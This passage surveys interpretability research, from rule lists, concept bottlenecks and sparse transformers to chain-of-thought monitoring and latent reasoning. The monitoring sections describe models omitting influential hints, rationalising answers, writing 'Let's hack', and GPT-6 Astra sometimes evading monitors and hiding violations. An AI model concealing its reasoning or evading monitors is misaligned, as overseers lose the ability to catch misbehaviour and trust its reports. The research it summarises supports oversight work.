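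An explanatory model can match another model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using only age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin worked with, so a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well by using race. Race would then appear to be the reason for a prediction, although the original model never received that information. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use for bail and parole. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too.

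Other explanations leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's output. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked much the same as the map for "transverse flute", so the maps showed which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them.

Rudin's preferred kind of model for the arrest problem fits in four lines:

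- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, by minimising

(share of people misclassified) + λ · (number of rules)

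With λ = 0.01, it adds a rule only if that lowers the error by at least one percentage point. A judge can see that the list leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and can allow for that. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 answers about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms contain at least one error.

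Rudin wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a black-box model. She suggested a rule that would bar such models from certain decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

Rudin's argument is most convincing against models that only imitate outputs. It also applies to the transcoder replacement for a whole language model, whose predictions often differed from the original's. But an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, "h2 is 1 only when both inputs are on" is true of one unit in the XOR network but doesn't describe the rest. An exact explanation can also be easier to read than the original. The XOR network written in h1 and h2 is more readable than the version written in r1 and r2, and it computes the same function. Rudin would presumably accept this case and recommend using the readable version.

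Rule lists suit data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. A single pixel or word piece means little by itself, so a network has to build its own features from many of them. Rudin describes a design for images, developed by Chen, Li, herself and others, that adds a layer of prototypes to the end of a deep network. During training, this layer selects parts of training images that are typical of a class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new photograph, the network measures how closely parts of it resemble the prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities for each species. These similarities are the actual inputs to the decision, but ordinary deep layers still compute them, and the readout doesn't show why those layers produce a high similarity score for two patches of feathers.

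### Routing predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concepts through which every prediction must pass. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for deep networks. Their model has two parts:

prediction = f(g(x))

The first part, g, turns an image x into one score per concept, and the second part, f, makes its prediction from those scores alone. For knee x-rays, g scored ten properties that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and f predicted the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale. For photographs of 200 bird species, g scored 112 attributes such as wing colour.

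To build such a model, a designer resizes one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one unit per concept, then trains the network on labelled concepts as well as labelled answers:

L = L_task + λ · L_concept

In joint training, a larger λ keeps the units closer to the concept labels. Designers can also train the two parts separately, with f learning from either the true concept labels or the scores that g produces.

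The main advantage is that a person can correct a concept by hand. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can change the bone-spur score and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted scores with the values recorded in the dataset. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. No radiologists took part, so the result shows what perfect corrections would achieve.

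The bottleneck models, which were trained to predict the concepts, also identified them more accurately than linear probes applied to an ordinary network after training. The bottleneck models got 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for the probes.

Correcting a score changes the model's estimate but doesn't show how changing the patient's condition would affect the disease. For example, swelling may help predict arthritis without causing it. Lowering the swelling score would then lower the predicted grade, but reducing the swelling itself would not treat the disease.

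Corrections can also reduce accuracy. When Koh and colleagues set λ to only 0.01 on the x-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate. The scores no longer closely matched the concepts they were named after, and f had learned to use them as they were.

### How concept scores leak

A score between 0 and 1 can carry much more information than a yes or a no. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) gives an example in which the task is to classify digits as odd or even. The only concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the dataset contains no 4s or 5s. Every true concept label is therefore "no", so the concepts should be useless for the task.

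But suppose the score for "is a 5" is 0.03 on every odd digit and 0.01 on every even one. Then f can tell odd digits from even ones perfectly by checking whether the score exceeds 0.02. A person reading the bottleneck would learn only that the digit is neither a 4 nor a 5, which doesn't explain why the model considers it odd. This problem is called leakage, because the scores contain information that their names don't cover. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), leakage can arise even when nothing in training encourages it, because projecting the images onto a few concept directions preserves some of their structure.

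*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the answer, c holds the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ holds the scores, and H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. If odd and even digits are equally common, c leaves one bit of uncertainty and the scores remove all of it, so the leakage is one bit.

The model is right that none of the digits is a 4 or a 5, so checking the accuracy of the concepts would not reveal the problem. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a better test, which gives a linear classifier only the concepts whose true labels correlate least with the answer, then adds the others one at a time. If the classifier does better with the model's scores than with the true labels, the scores are leaking information.

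Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop the leakage in the digit example, but Mahinpei and colleagues warn that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take. Margeloiu and colleagues reported in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) that the learned concepts don't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Their evidence comes from post-hoc explanation methods, so some of Rudin's doubts about such methods apply to it.

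Some researchers don't want to eliminate leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that forcing the predictor to work from the bottleneck alone can badly degrade its performance, which is likely when the list of concepts is incomplete. Some designs therefore give the predictor a side channel that bypasses the concepts. Koh and colleagues had considered such a channel and recognized its drawback. If a radiologist deletes a bone spur from the concept layer, the side channel may still carry the network's own evidence for it.

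### A concept layer in a language model

A list of 112 attributes can't cover all the knowledge a language model needs. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, used a much longer list and explicitly allowed for whatever the list missed. Its 8-billion-parameter model generates text by filling in masked tokens. The company released the weights in February 2026 with the post *Steerling-8B*.

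Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the automated pipeline that produced the concept labels. The pipeline extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from documents, merged them into about 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator model that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text.

A concept module sits between the transformer's last layer and the unembedding. In simplified form, it writes the hidden state at each position as a sum of three parts:

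h = Σ a_i·k_i + Σ b_j·u_j + r

Each k_i is the direction of a supervised concept, and a_i is its strength. Each u_j is the direction of one of about 100,000 further concepts that emerge during training, and b_j is its strength. The residual r is what is left.

The unembedding is linear, so the score of a word with output vector w splits in the same way:

w·h = Σ a_i·(w·k_i) + Σ b_j·(w·u_j) + w·r

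Suppose the model is scoring the word "court". A concept for legal proceedings has a strength of 2, and its direction has a dot product of 1.5 with the word's vector, so it contributes 3. If the discovered concepts add 1 and the residual adds 0.5, the total is 4.5. Switching off the legal concept lowers the score to exactly 1.5. In attribution graphs, contributions add up only if the attention weights are frozen, but this model adds the contributions itself as its last step. The result is exact only for scores, because a word's probability also depends on the scores of all the other words.

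Guide Labs reports from its own measurements that the concept module supplies more than 84% of the token-level contribution on held-out text. It also reports that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks, and that the model detects known concepts with an AUC of 96.2%. (AUC is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it.) The 84% includes discovered concepts, which nobody named in advance, so the share from supervised concepts, which have labels from the list, must be smaller.

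Guide Labs set itself five conditions for a valid readout. It must be part of the forward computation, agree with the effects of interventions, and rely only on interventions that training has prepared the model for. Its variables must have descriptions that people understand, and they must account for enough of the prediction. The third condition addresses a problem with the XOR experiments, where setting h2 to 0 put the network into a state it never reaches on its own. Steerling's training used masked tokens throughout, so hiding part of the prompt produces the kind of input it was trained on.

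The most obvious objection is that the transformer beneath the module, which holds only 4% of the parameters, is as opaque as any other. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a readout might list Texas and state capitals as the concepts behind "Austin", but it would not show how the earlier layers got from Dallas to Texas, the step that the attribution graph revealed. An SAE on the last layer of an ordinary model would also give an exact split, with its reconstruction error as the residual. Steerling's training adds a set of labels and pushes the model to route its prediction through them.

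A sceptical forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, suggests that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable while the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do have an effect, because the scores are computed from the concept strengths and change when someone edits them. The suspicion is more plausible if it is about what the concepts mean. The strength of "legal proceedings" could carry information unrelated to law, just as the score for "is a 5" carried information about whether a digit was odd. The 84% figure can't rule this out, since leaked information also counts as a contribution from the concept module.

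### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the network's connections and, unlike Guide Labs, prescribed no concepts. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every neuron reads from every entry of the residual stream. Their transformers, trained on Python code, lack nearly all of these connections.

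Training starts with a dense network. After each update, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. The share it keeps shrinks gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 stays nonzero. A milder constraint on activations keeps about a quarter of them nonzero at each point where a component reads or writes.

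A neuron with only a few connections can't easily use a concept spread over hundreds of entries, which favors keeping each concept in one place. The zero weights also give the residual stream the privileged basis that it lacks in a dense transformer, because rotating the coordinates would make most of them nonzero. Single entries of the stream, called channels, are therefore more likely to be meaningful.

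To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it. Their pruning method gives every node, such as a neuron or an attention channel, a switch:

x_i → x_i · s_i, with s_i = 0 or 1

A node that is switched off stays fixed at its average value over the training data, rather than at zero. An optimiser sets the switches to minimise a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the method uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

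At any given loss, the circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. The circuits could do the tasks on their own, and removing them from the full network severely damaged its performance.

### How the model closes a quotation mark

The clearest circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes strings in Python code. Python accepts strings in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The model therefore has to track which kind opened the string, and it does so in two steps.

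First, two neurons in the earliest MLP process the opening quotation mark and write to two channels of the residual stream. One channel is positive for either kind of mark, so it indicates the start of a string. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it encodes which kind opened the string.

Later, an attention head uses the first channel as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, its query is a fixed positive number, so positions with a high key get high attention scores. Suppose the opening mark gets a score of 6 and each of 20 other tokens gets a score of 0. Softmax then assigns the opening mark e⁶/(e⁶ + 20), or about 95% of the attention. The head copies the value from that position, and the sign of that value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

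Gao and colleagues spent roughly a day on each circuit they interpreted by hand. The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. With so few connections, the researchers think someone could have worked out the circuit from the weights without knowing the task. When they checked the circuit's parts on ordinary code, some but not all kept exactly the same meaning.

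Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a second head compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, for example, the circuit could distinguish a nested list with two opening brackets among ten tokens (an average of 0.2) from a flat list with one (0.1). But a nested list of 40 tokens would average only 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat list. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and found it in the full, unpruned model. They could also make the model close a flat list twice by putting a comment with a stray opening bracket before it. Similarly capable dense models also failed on long lists, so the weakness is not specific to sparse training.

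This explanation was harder to find than the one for quotation marks. The six channels in the simplified account have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts that account leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated the main results but presented evidence that the pruned circuits don't reflect the model's real computation. This is possible because pruning looks for any small set of parts that can do the task while everything else is fixed at its average, and the full network may do the task differently. Gao and colleagues say that this kind of test measures faithfulness imperfectly. The failures on long lists are better evidence for the bracket circuit because they occurred in the full network.

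### Coupling a sparse model to a dense one

Weight-sparse models are so expensive to train and run that Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the frontier. In the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to train a new model a downside, but he accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean. Guide Labs treats the readable model as its product, while the OpenAI team would like to use readable models to learn about ordinary ones.

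They therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a "bridge" before each attention layer and MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that converts dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that does the reverse. The training rewards accurate conversion. It also rewards matching the dense model's output in hybrid runs, which begin in one model and finish in the other.

A researcher can then choose a readable channel in the sparse model and translate a change to it:

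change in dense activation = α · (c_single − c_double) · d

In this formula, c_single and c_double are the channel's activations for the two kinds of quotation mark, d is the direction the bridge assigns to the channel, and α sets the strength of the change from 0 to 1. When Gao and colleagues applied this change to a four-layer dense model that was reading a double-quoted string, the probability of a closing single quotation mark rose steeply. In a second test, editing a channel that marks lines ending in a colon had a weaker effect.

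The researchers call these results preliminary. The edits show that the bridge can find directions that affect the dense model's behavior, much as the edited NLA explanations did for Claude, but not that the dense model reaches its answer through the same circuit.

### Explaining single weights

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, 2026) asked whether a person could understand one weight across all the text a model was trained on. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions describing those places. For one weight in the OpenAI model, the best function checked whether the current word was "import" or "from".

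They tested each function by restoring the weight only where the function applied, and then only where it didn't:

recovery = 1 − (E_on − E_0) / (E_zero − E_0)

inverse = 1 − (E_off − E_0) / (E_zero − E_0)

E_0 is the loss of the intact model, and E_zero is the loss without the weight. E_on is the loss when the weight is active only where the function applies, and E_off is the loss when it is active only everywhere else. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the function applies brings the loss down to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only everywhere else brings the loss down to 2.008, the inverse is 0.2. A weight passed if its recovery was at least 0.75 and its inverse at most 0.25. The function also had to apply to no more than half of the text, to exclude empty descriptions.

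Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero MLP weights from four small models, including a sparse and a dense model that Drori trained on simple stories. The table shows the share of sampled weights that passed when tested on text not used to write the descriptions.

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
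| Drori's dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which matches neither column. It also concludes that the great majority of parameters in these models have an explanation, but this includes the zeros, which make up 98 or 99% of the weights and need no explanation. On the strict measure, at least 85% of the nonzero weights remain unexplained.

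The gap between sparse and dense models is more informative than the rates themselves. It held whichever language model wrote the descriptions, although that choice moved the rates by up to 30 percentage points. Some gap was to be expected, because superposition gives little reason to think that a single weight in a dense model has only one role.

The functions could refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that responds to mentions of a person would count as unexplained even if its role were simple. A reader can learn from a function that passes when a weight matters, but not what it computes. In the OpenAI model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights. The method linked different weights to one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, which is more detailed than the label "detects digits", but it did not explain what the neuron's output is for.

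## Having the network write out its reasoning

Many language models already write out part of their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, without the design changes that concept layers and sparse weights require. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought. Asking a model to produce one also tends to improve its answers, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, using reinforcement learning that rewards the final answer.

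Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for overseeing AI systems by reading their written reasoning, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, among others. They point out that when training puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, the text may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. A monitor, usually a second language model, can read the text and flag or block a suspicious action, without anyone having to train a lens or a verbaliser first.

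### Why long computations pass through the text

While a transformer produces a token, information moves up from one layer to the next, and attention carries it from earlier positions to later ones. It can't move down, so layer 10 can't use what layer 40 computed at an earlier position. Only the chosen token returns to the first layer, as input to the next forward pass.

The number of layers in a model limits how many steps it can take in a row without writing. Suppose a task has 100 steps that each need the previous result, one step takes four layers, and the model has 60 layers. A single pass can complete at most 15 steps. To get further, the model has to use its text as working memory, writing down something that preserves its progress at least six times before it reaches the answer.

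The argument also assumes that people can understand what the model writes. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, since a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect current models to use words much as people do, because the models learned from human writing.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) give the first premise a numerical measure, opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest computation a model can do between two points that people can read. To measure it, they break the computation into elementary operations that either combine two numbers, as in addition or multiplication, or apply a simple function such as ReLU to one number. The depth is the number of operations on the longest path, in the shallowest arrangement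 that gives the same outputs. They limit the size of the arrangement because a giant table of stored answers would otherwise make every network look shallow.

The XOR network shows why the definition uses the shallowest arrangement. When the output is computed as h1 − 2·h2, the longest path has five operations: add the inputs, subtract 1, apply the ReLU, multiply by −2 and add h1. But the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, so one addition followed by one piecewise function gives the same result, and the depth is at most two.

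Nobody can search through every arrangement for a large model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, the bound is

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20·log₂ T

Here T is the number of tokens in the text. Attention has to add up numbers from T positions, and adding them in pairs takes log₂ T rounds. Doubling the text's length therefore adds only 20 operations, and the bound at the model's maximum length is 11,662. For Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the calculations, it is 4,490. This kind of bound limits what a model could do without writing, but it doesn't measure what the model has learned to do.

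*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from Redwood Research, proposes a related measure that developers can calculate before training. Across open models, the measure correlates strongly with the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years.

### What the argument leaves out

The argument covers only tasks that are too long for the network's layers to complete in one pass. On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning even though it doesn't need to, and monitors have caught misbehaviour by reading phrases such as "Let's hack" in that text. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity, as opposed to a necessity, and warn that it could disappear. Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can make the text less informative, so developers try to avoid doing this in training.

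Even on a hard task, the argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. The incriminating part might be short enough for the model to carry out in its activations without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms would require extended planning, but they call this an open question.

The text can also be a rationalisation, which *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes as plausible reasoning that the model generates after settling on an answer and that plays no part in producing it. Researchers can test for this by editing the text. If they change "12 × 13 = 156" to "12 × 13 = 165" and the final answer changes to match, the model was using that line, though it may have used something else as well. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work by Dutta and colleagues in which models followed the written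 steps and took a shortcut at the same time, with the two pathways converging in later layers. Attribution graphs can distinguish reasoning the model used from rationalisation, but only for one prompt at a time.

### Hint experiments

To test whether a model's chain of thought discloses what influenced its answer, researchers often add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the hint leads the model to choose A, they check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Anthropic used this design in its system cards for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and in the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The main finding was that reasoning models often leave out factors that clearly influence their answers.

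Models vary widely in how often they disclose a hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A Claude Sonnet model judged whether each text acknowledged the hint, and a second, two-stage method often gave quite different figures for the same models.

| Model | Disclosure, two-stage method | Disclosure, Sonnet judge | Gap in percentage points |
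|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% | +23.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% | +20.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% | +7.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% | −9.1 |

Changing the judge shifts DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate by 20 percentage points and reverses the order of the two OLMo models, so a single disclosure rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models disclosed cues significantly more often than ordinary models, even after accounting for false positives.

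The main reply to these experiments is that a model does not need to write about an easy hint. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this reply on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It first measured how confidently each model could work out a clue without writing anything. The three clues it copied from Anthropic were all trivial by this measure, as the models were at least 99% confident in the right answer.

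METR then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002, and another hid it in an email exchange about a donkey eating pasta. METR also replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve or guess, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue.

In 21,272 runs where the clue was too hard to use without writing out reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue. METR's standard is looser than Anthropic's. A model that claimed to have seen "multiply 8 and 2" in a dream, and then worked through the rest of the clue, would pass METR's test but fail Anthropic's. By Anthropic's standard, the models were unreliable even on complex clues.

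METR also had OpenAI's o3 judge whether a model had used a clue, showing it the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue. The judge detected 99.3% of the cases in which a model had used a clue and correctly found no clue use in 96.2% of the runs without clues. Its detection rate was still 99% for clues that the models could use without writing out any reasoning, so reasoning that doesn't mention a clue can still reveal that the model used one. When a model correctly answers a problem it can't solve unaided, a missing derivation is a sign that it used a clue.

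These results come from an artificial setting. The models normally ignored the clues (Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of them more than 85% of the time), so METR used a prompt it calls rather unnatural to make them use the clues. That prompt could also have encouraged the models to mention the clues, although the overall results didn't change when METR tried modest adversarial prompting to make the models conceal their use of the clues.

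Researchers still disagree about what an omission means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that counting every unmentioned hint as unfaithfulness assumes a step-by-step narrative could cleanly capture a transformer's internal computation. Barez, Wu and Arcuschin (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, look instead at how researchers use the text. They examined 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that about 21.7% built methods or safety arguments that would fail if the text were unfaithful. They recommend checking faithfulness before relying on the text as an explanation, but would still use it for monitoring. The text can help detect a problem without explaining it, and METR's results support this more modest use.

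### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a suite of tests for it in December 2025, and other researchers have since applied these tests to their own models. In each test one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The suite has three types of test:

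- Intervention tests change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs certain theorems, and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask about a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model's code cheats.

A monitor that flags everything would catch all misbehaviour, so the score has to penalise false alarms as well. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula:

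g-mean² = (share of true cases caught) × (share of other cases cleared)

A monitor that catches 90% of the true cases and clears 80% of the others scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Intervention tests need extra care because a model's answers vary by chance. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes collecting 30 responses with each change and 30 without it. The procedure first selects the cases where the change has a detectable effect, then estimates the score from different responses, because reusing the same ones would favour cases where chance had exaggerated the effect. Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model of similar size, on the process tests and on one test of gaming a task.

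In these tests, monitors that read the chain of thought do substantially better than monitors that see only actions and answers. Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, but shortening it doesn't always make monitoring harder. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) trained three open models to reason more briefly. The shorter texts were less useful for predicting the models' answers to related questions, but the models acknowledged biasing hints about as often as before. Where monitorability fell, the drop depended on how much the training had compressed the text, not on its final length.

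A less demanding approach is to have a language model grade the text directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) provides a prompt for scoring legibility (how easily a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A well-written rationalisation could score highly on both, so these grades can't replace tests that compare the text with what the model did.

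### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, published with the model on 3 September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the suite on both models at several reasoning lengths and with three kinds of monitor, and gives the details in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
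|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long texts |
| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the first gap arises because Astra more often produces short or even empty chains of thought, which leave out the evidence a monitor needs. But on two of the tests, one about destructive actions and one about health questions that include a patient's opinion, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its reasoning was as long as Sol's. The added information shifted Astra's answers, but its written rationale looked independent of that information. Astra's higher score for actions and answers came partly from citing hints more openly in some final answers, but in another test it came from hiding a violation more clumsily.

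The UK AI Security Institute tested how well Astra solves competition mathematics problems in a single forward pass, without writing out its reasoning. It estimated that Astra solves half of the problems that take humans 30.9 minutes, while Sol solves half of those that take 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its estimate for Astra.

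If the increase is real, it weakens the serial-depth argument in practice. The number of layers limits how many steps a model can take in a row, but a better-trained model may do much more within the same limit. METR's division between easy and hard clues also has to change with each model, because a clue that one model must work out in writing may be trivial for its successor.

OpenAI also found that Astra has much more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and that it could sometimes evade monitoring when instructed to. Monitors that also saw Astra's actions generally did much better, although OpenAI doubts its own ability to reliably catch deliberate underperformance. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text, so tasks that require long reasoning should remain easier to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control and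 monitorability across 12 models and found that whether greater control came with lower monitorability depended on the kind of control and the kind of test.

The cause of the decline is disputed. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, and it doesn't blame the architecture for Astra's greater control. The commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes Korbak attributing the drop in monitorability to "a jump in intelligence", but argues that the drop is too large for improved capabilities alone to explain. It suggests that recurrent depth, a technique for reusing layers, may have contributed, though it accepts that Astra uses only a little of it. No published experiment has tested either explanation by varying one factor and holding the others fixed. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), concedes that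 "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

### Reasoning in vectors

A token is a narrow channel. With a vocabulary of 100,000 it can carry about 17 bits, while the vector it comes from has thousands of entries. Latent reasoning avoids this restriction by keeping the intermediate steps as vectors. In the continuous chain of thought that Hao and colleagues proposed in 2024, known as Coconut, the model skips the choice of a word and feeds its final activation straight back to the first layer:

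ordinary reasoning: next input = embedding(chosen token)

latent reasoning: next input = h_final

When a model reasons in latent vectors instead of written tokens, information can move from later layers back to earlier ones without passing through text. If people can't read the vectors, an opaque path can run through every layer once per step. For Gemma 3 27B, replacing 1,000 written tokens with 1,000 latent steps would raise the bound on opaque depth from 11,662 to about 11.7 million.

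Other designs add depth in different ways. In a looped, or recurrent-depth, model, going from four loops to eight roughly doubles the depth of the looped part. In an older kind of recurrent network, each position passes its state to the next one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare how the depth grows with L layers, T tokens and vectors of D entries:

transformer: L·(log T + log D)

recurrent network: (L + T)·log D

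In the recurrent network T is outside the logarithm, so a text of 100,000 tokens allows a path with at least 100,000 steps.

These figures depend on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a logit lens could decode the vectors in a Coconut-style model. A text diffusion model refines a stretch of text over several passes, and they suggest that the draft tokens from each pass could count as readable, which would shorten the model's opaque paths. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compared a model of this kind with the corresponding Gemma model on the monitorability tests and found them similarly monitorable, even though DiffusionGemma wrote less. The comparison leaves out the outcome-property type, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one available test.

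Suitably aimed Jacobian lenses recovered usable words from the intermediate vectors of the looped models Ouro and Huginn, so such vectors aren't wholly opaque. But a lens gives a weaker guarantee than written text, because a vector may carry information that the lens's list of words leaves out. When a model writes out its reasoning, only the written token returns to the first layer.

Looping can also affect the text that a model still writes. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models with six and eight loops instead of the usual four, on questions that included a user's guess. With more loops, the models wrote less often that they were relying on the guess, and tended instead to present it as an independent check on their own reasoning or, in some tests, not to mention it. The texts stayed about the same length on most tasks and the models still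 reasoned well, so neither shorter text nor poor performance explains the change. On some tasks monitorability hardly changed, and the models kept acknowledging the guess.

According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's use of loops than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until people could no longer read the reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Opaque depth could be part of such a standard because developers can calculate it before training a model, but the Astra results suggest that they would also need to test what the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

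## Testing behaviour instead of inspecting the computation

Behavioural evaluation, which judges a model by its outputs alone, is the default way to assess a deep network, as Barez and colleagues note. It includes benchmarks (sets of tasks with known answers) and red-teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke harmful outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds experiments borrowed from psychology and cognitive science. Some sceptics of inspection claim that it cannot work. Others claim only that testing deserves more effort than inspection, which could be true even if inspection works fairly well.

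*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers, sets out much of the case against trying to trace a model's behaviour to particular neurons and circuits. They base their argument on the complexity of neural networks and the record of mechanistic interpretability research. Other sceptics compare AI with medicine, or warn that a partial view of a model creates false confidence.

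### Whether a short description can be accurate

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare neural networks with the weather, living things and the human mind. Scientists study such systems through their large-scale patterns, and no meteorologist follows single molecules. People can't fully explain their own choices either. A driver who picks one of two similar parking spots often can't say why. The argument rests on three premises:

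- An explanation is useful only if a person can hold it in mind.
- Much of a model's complexity serves unusual cases that no simple rule covers.
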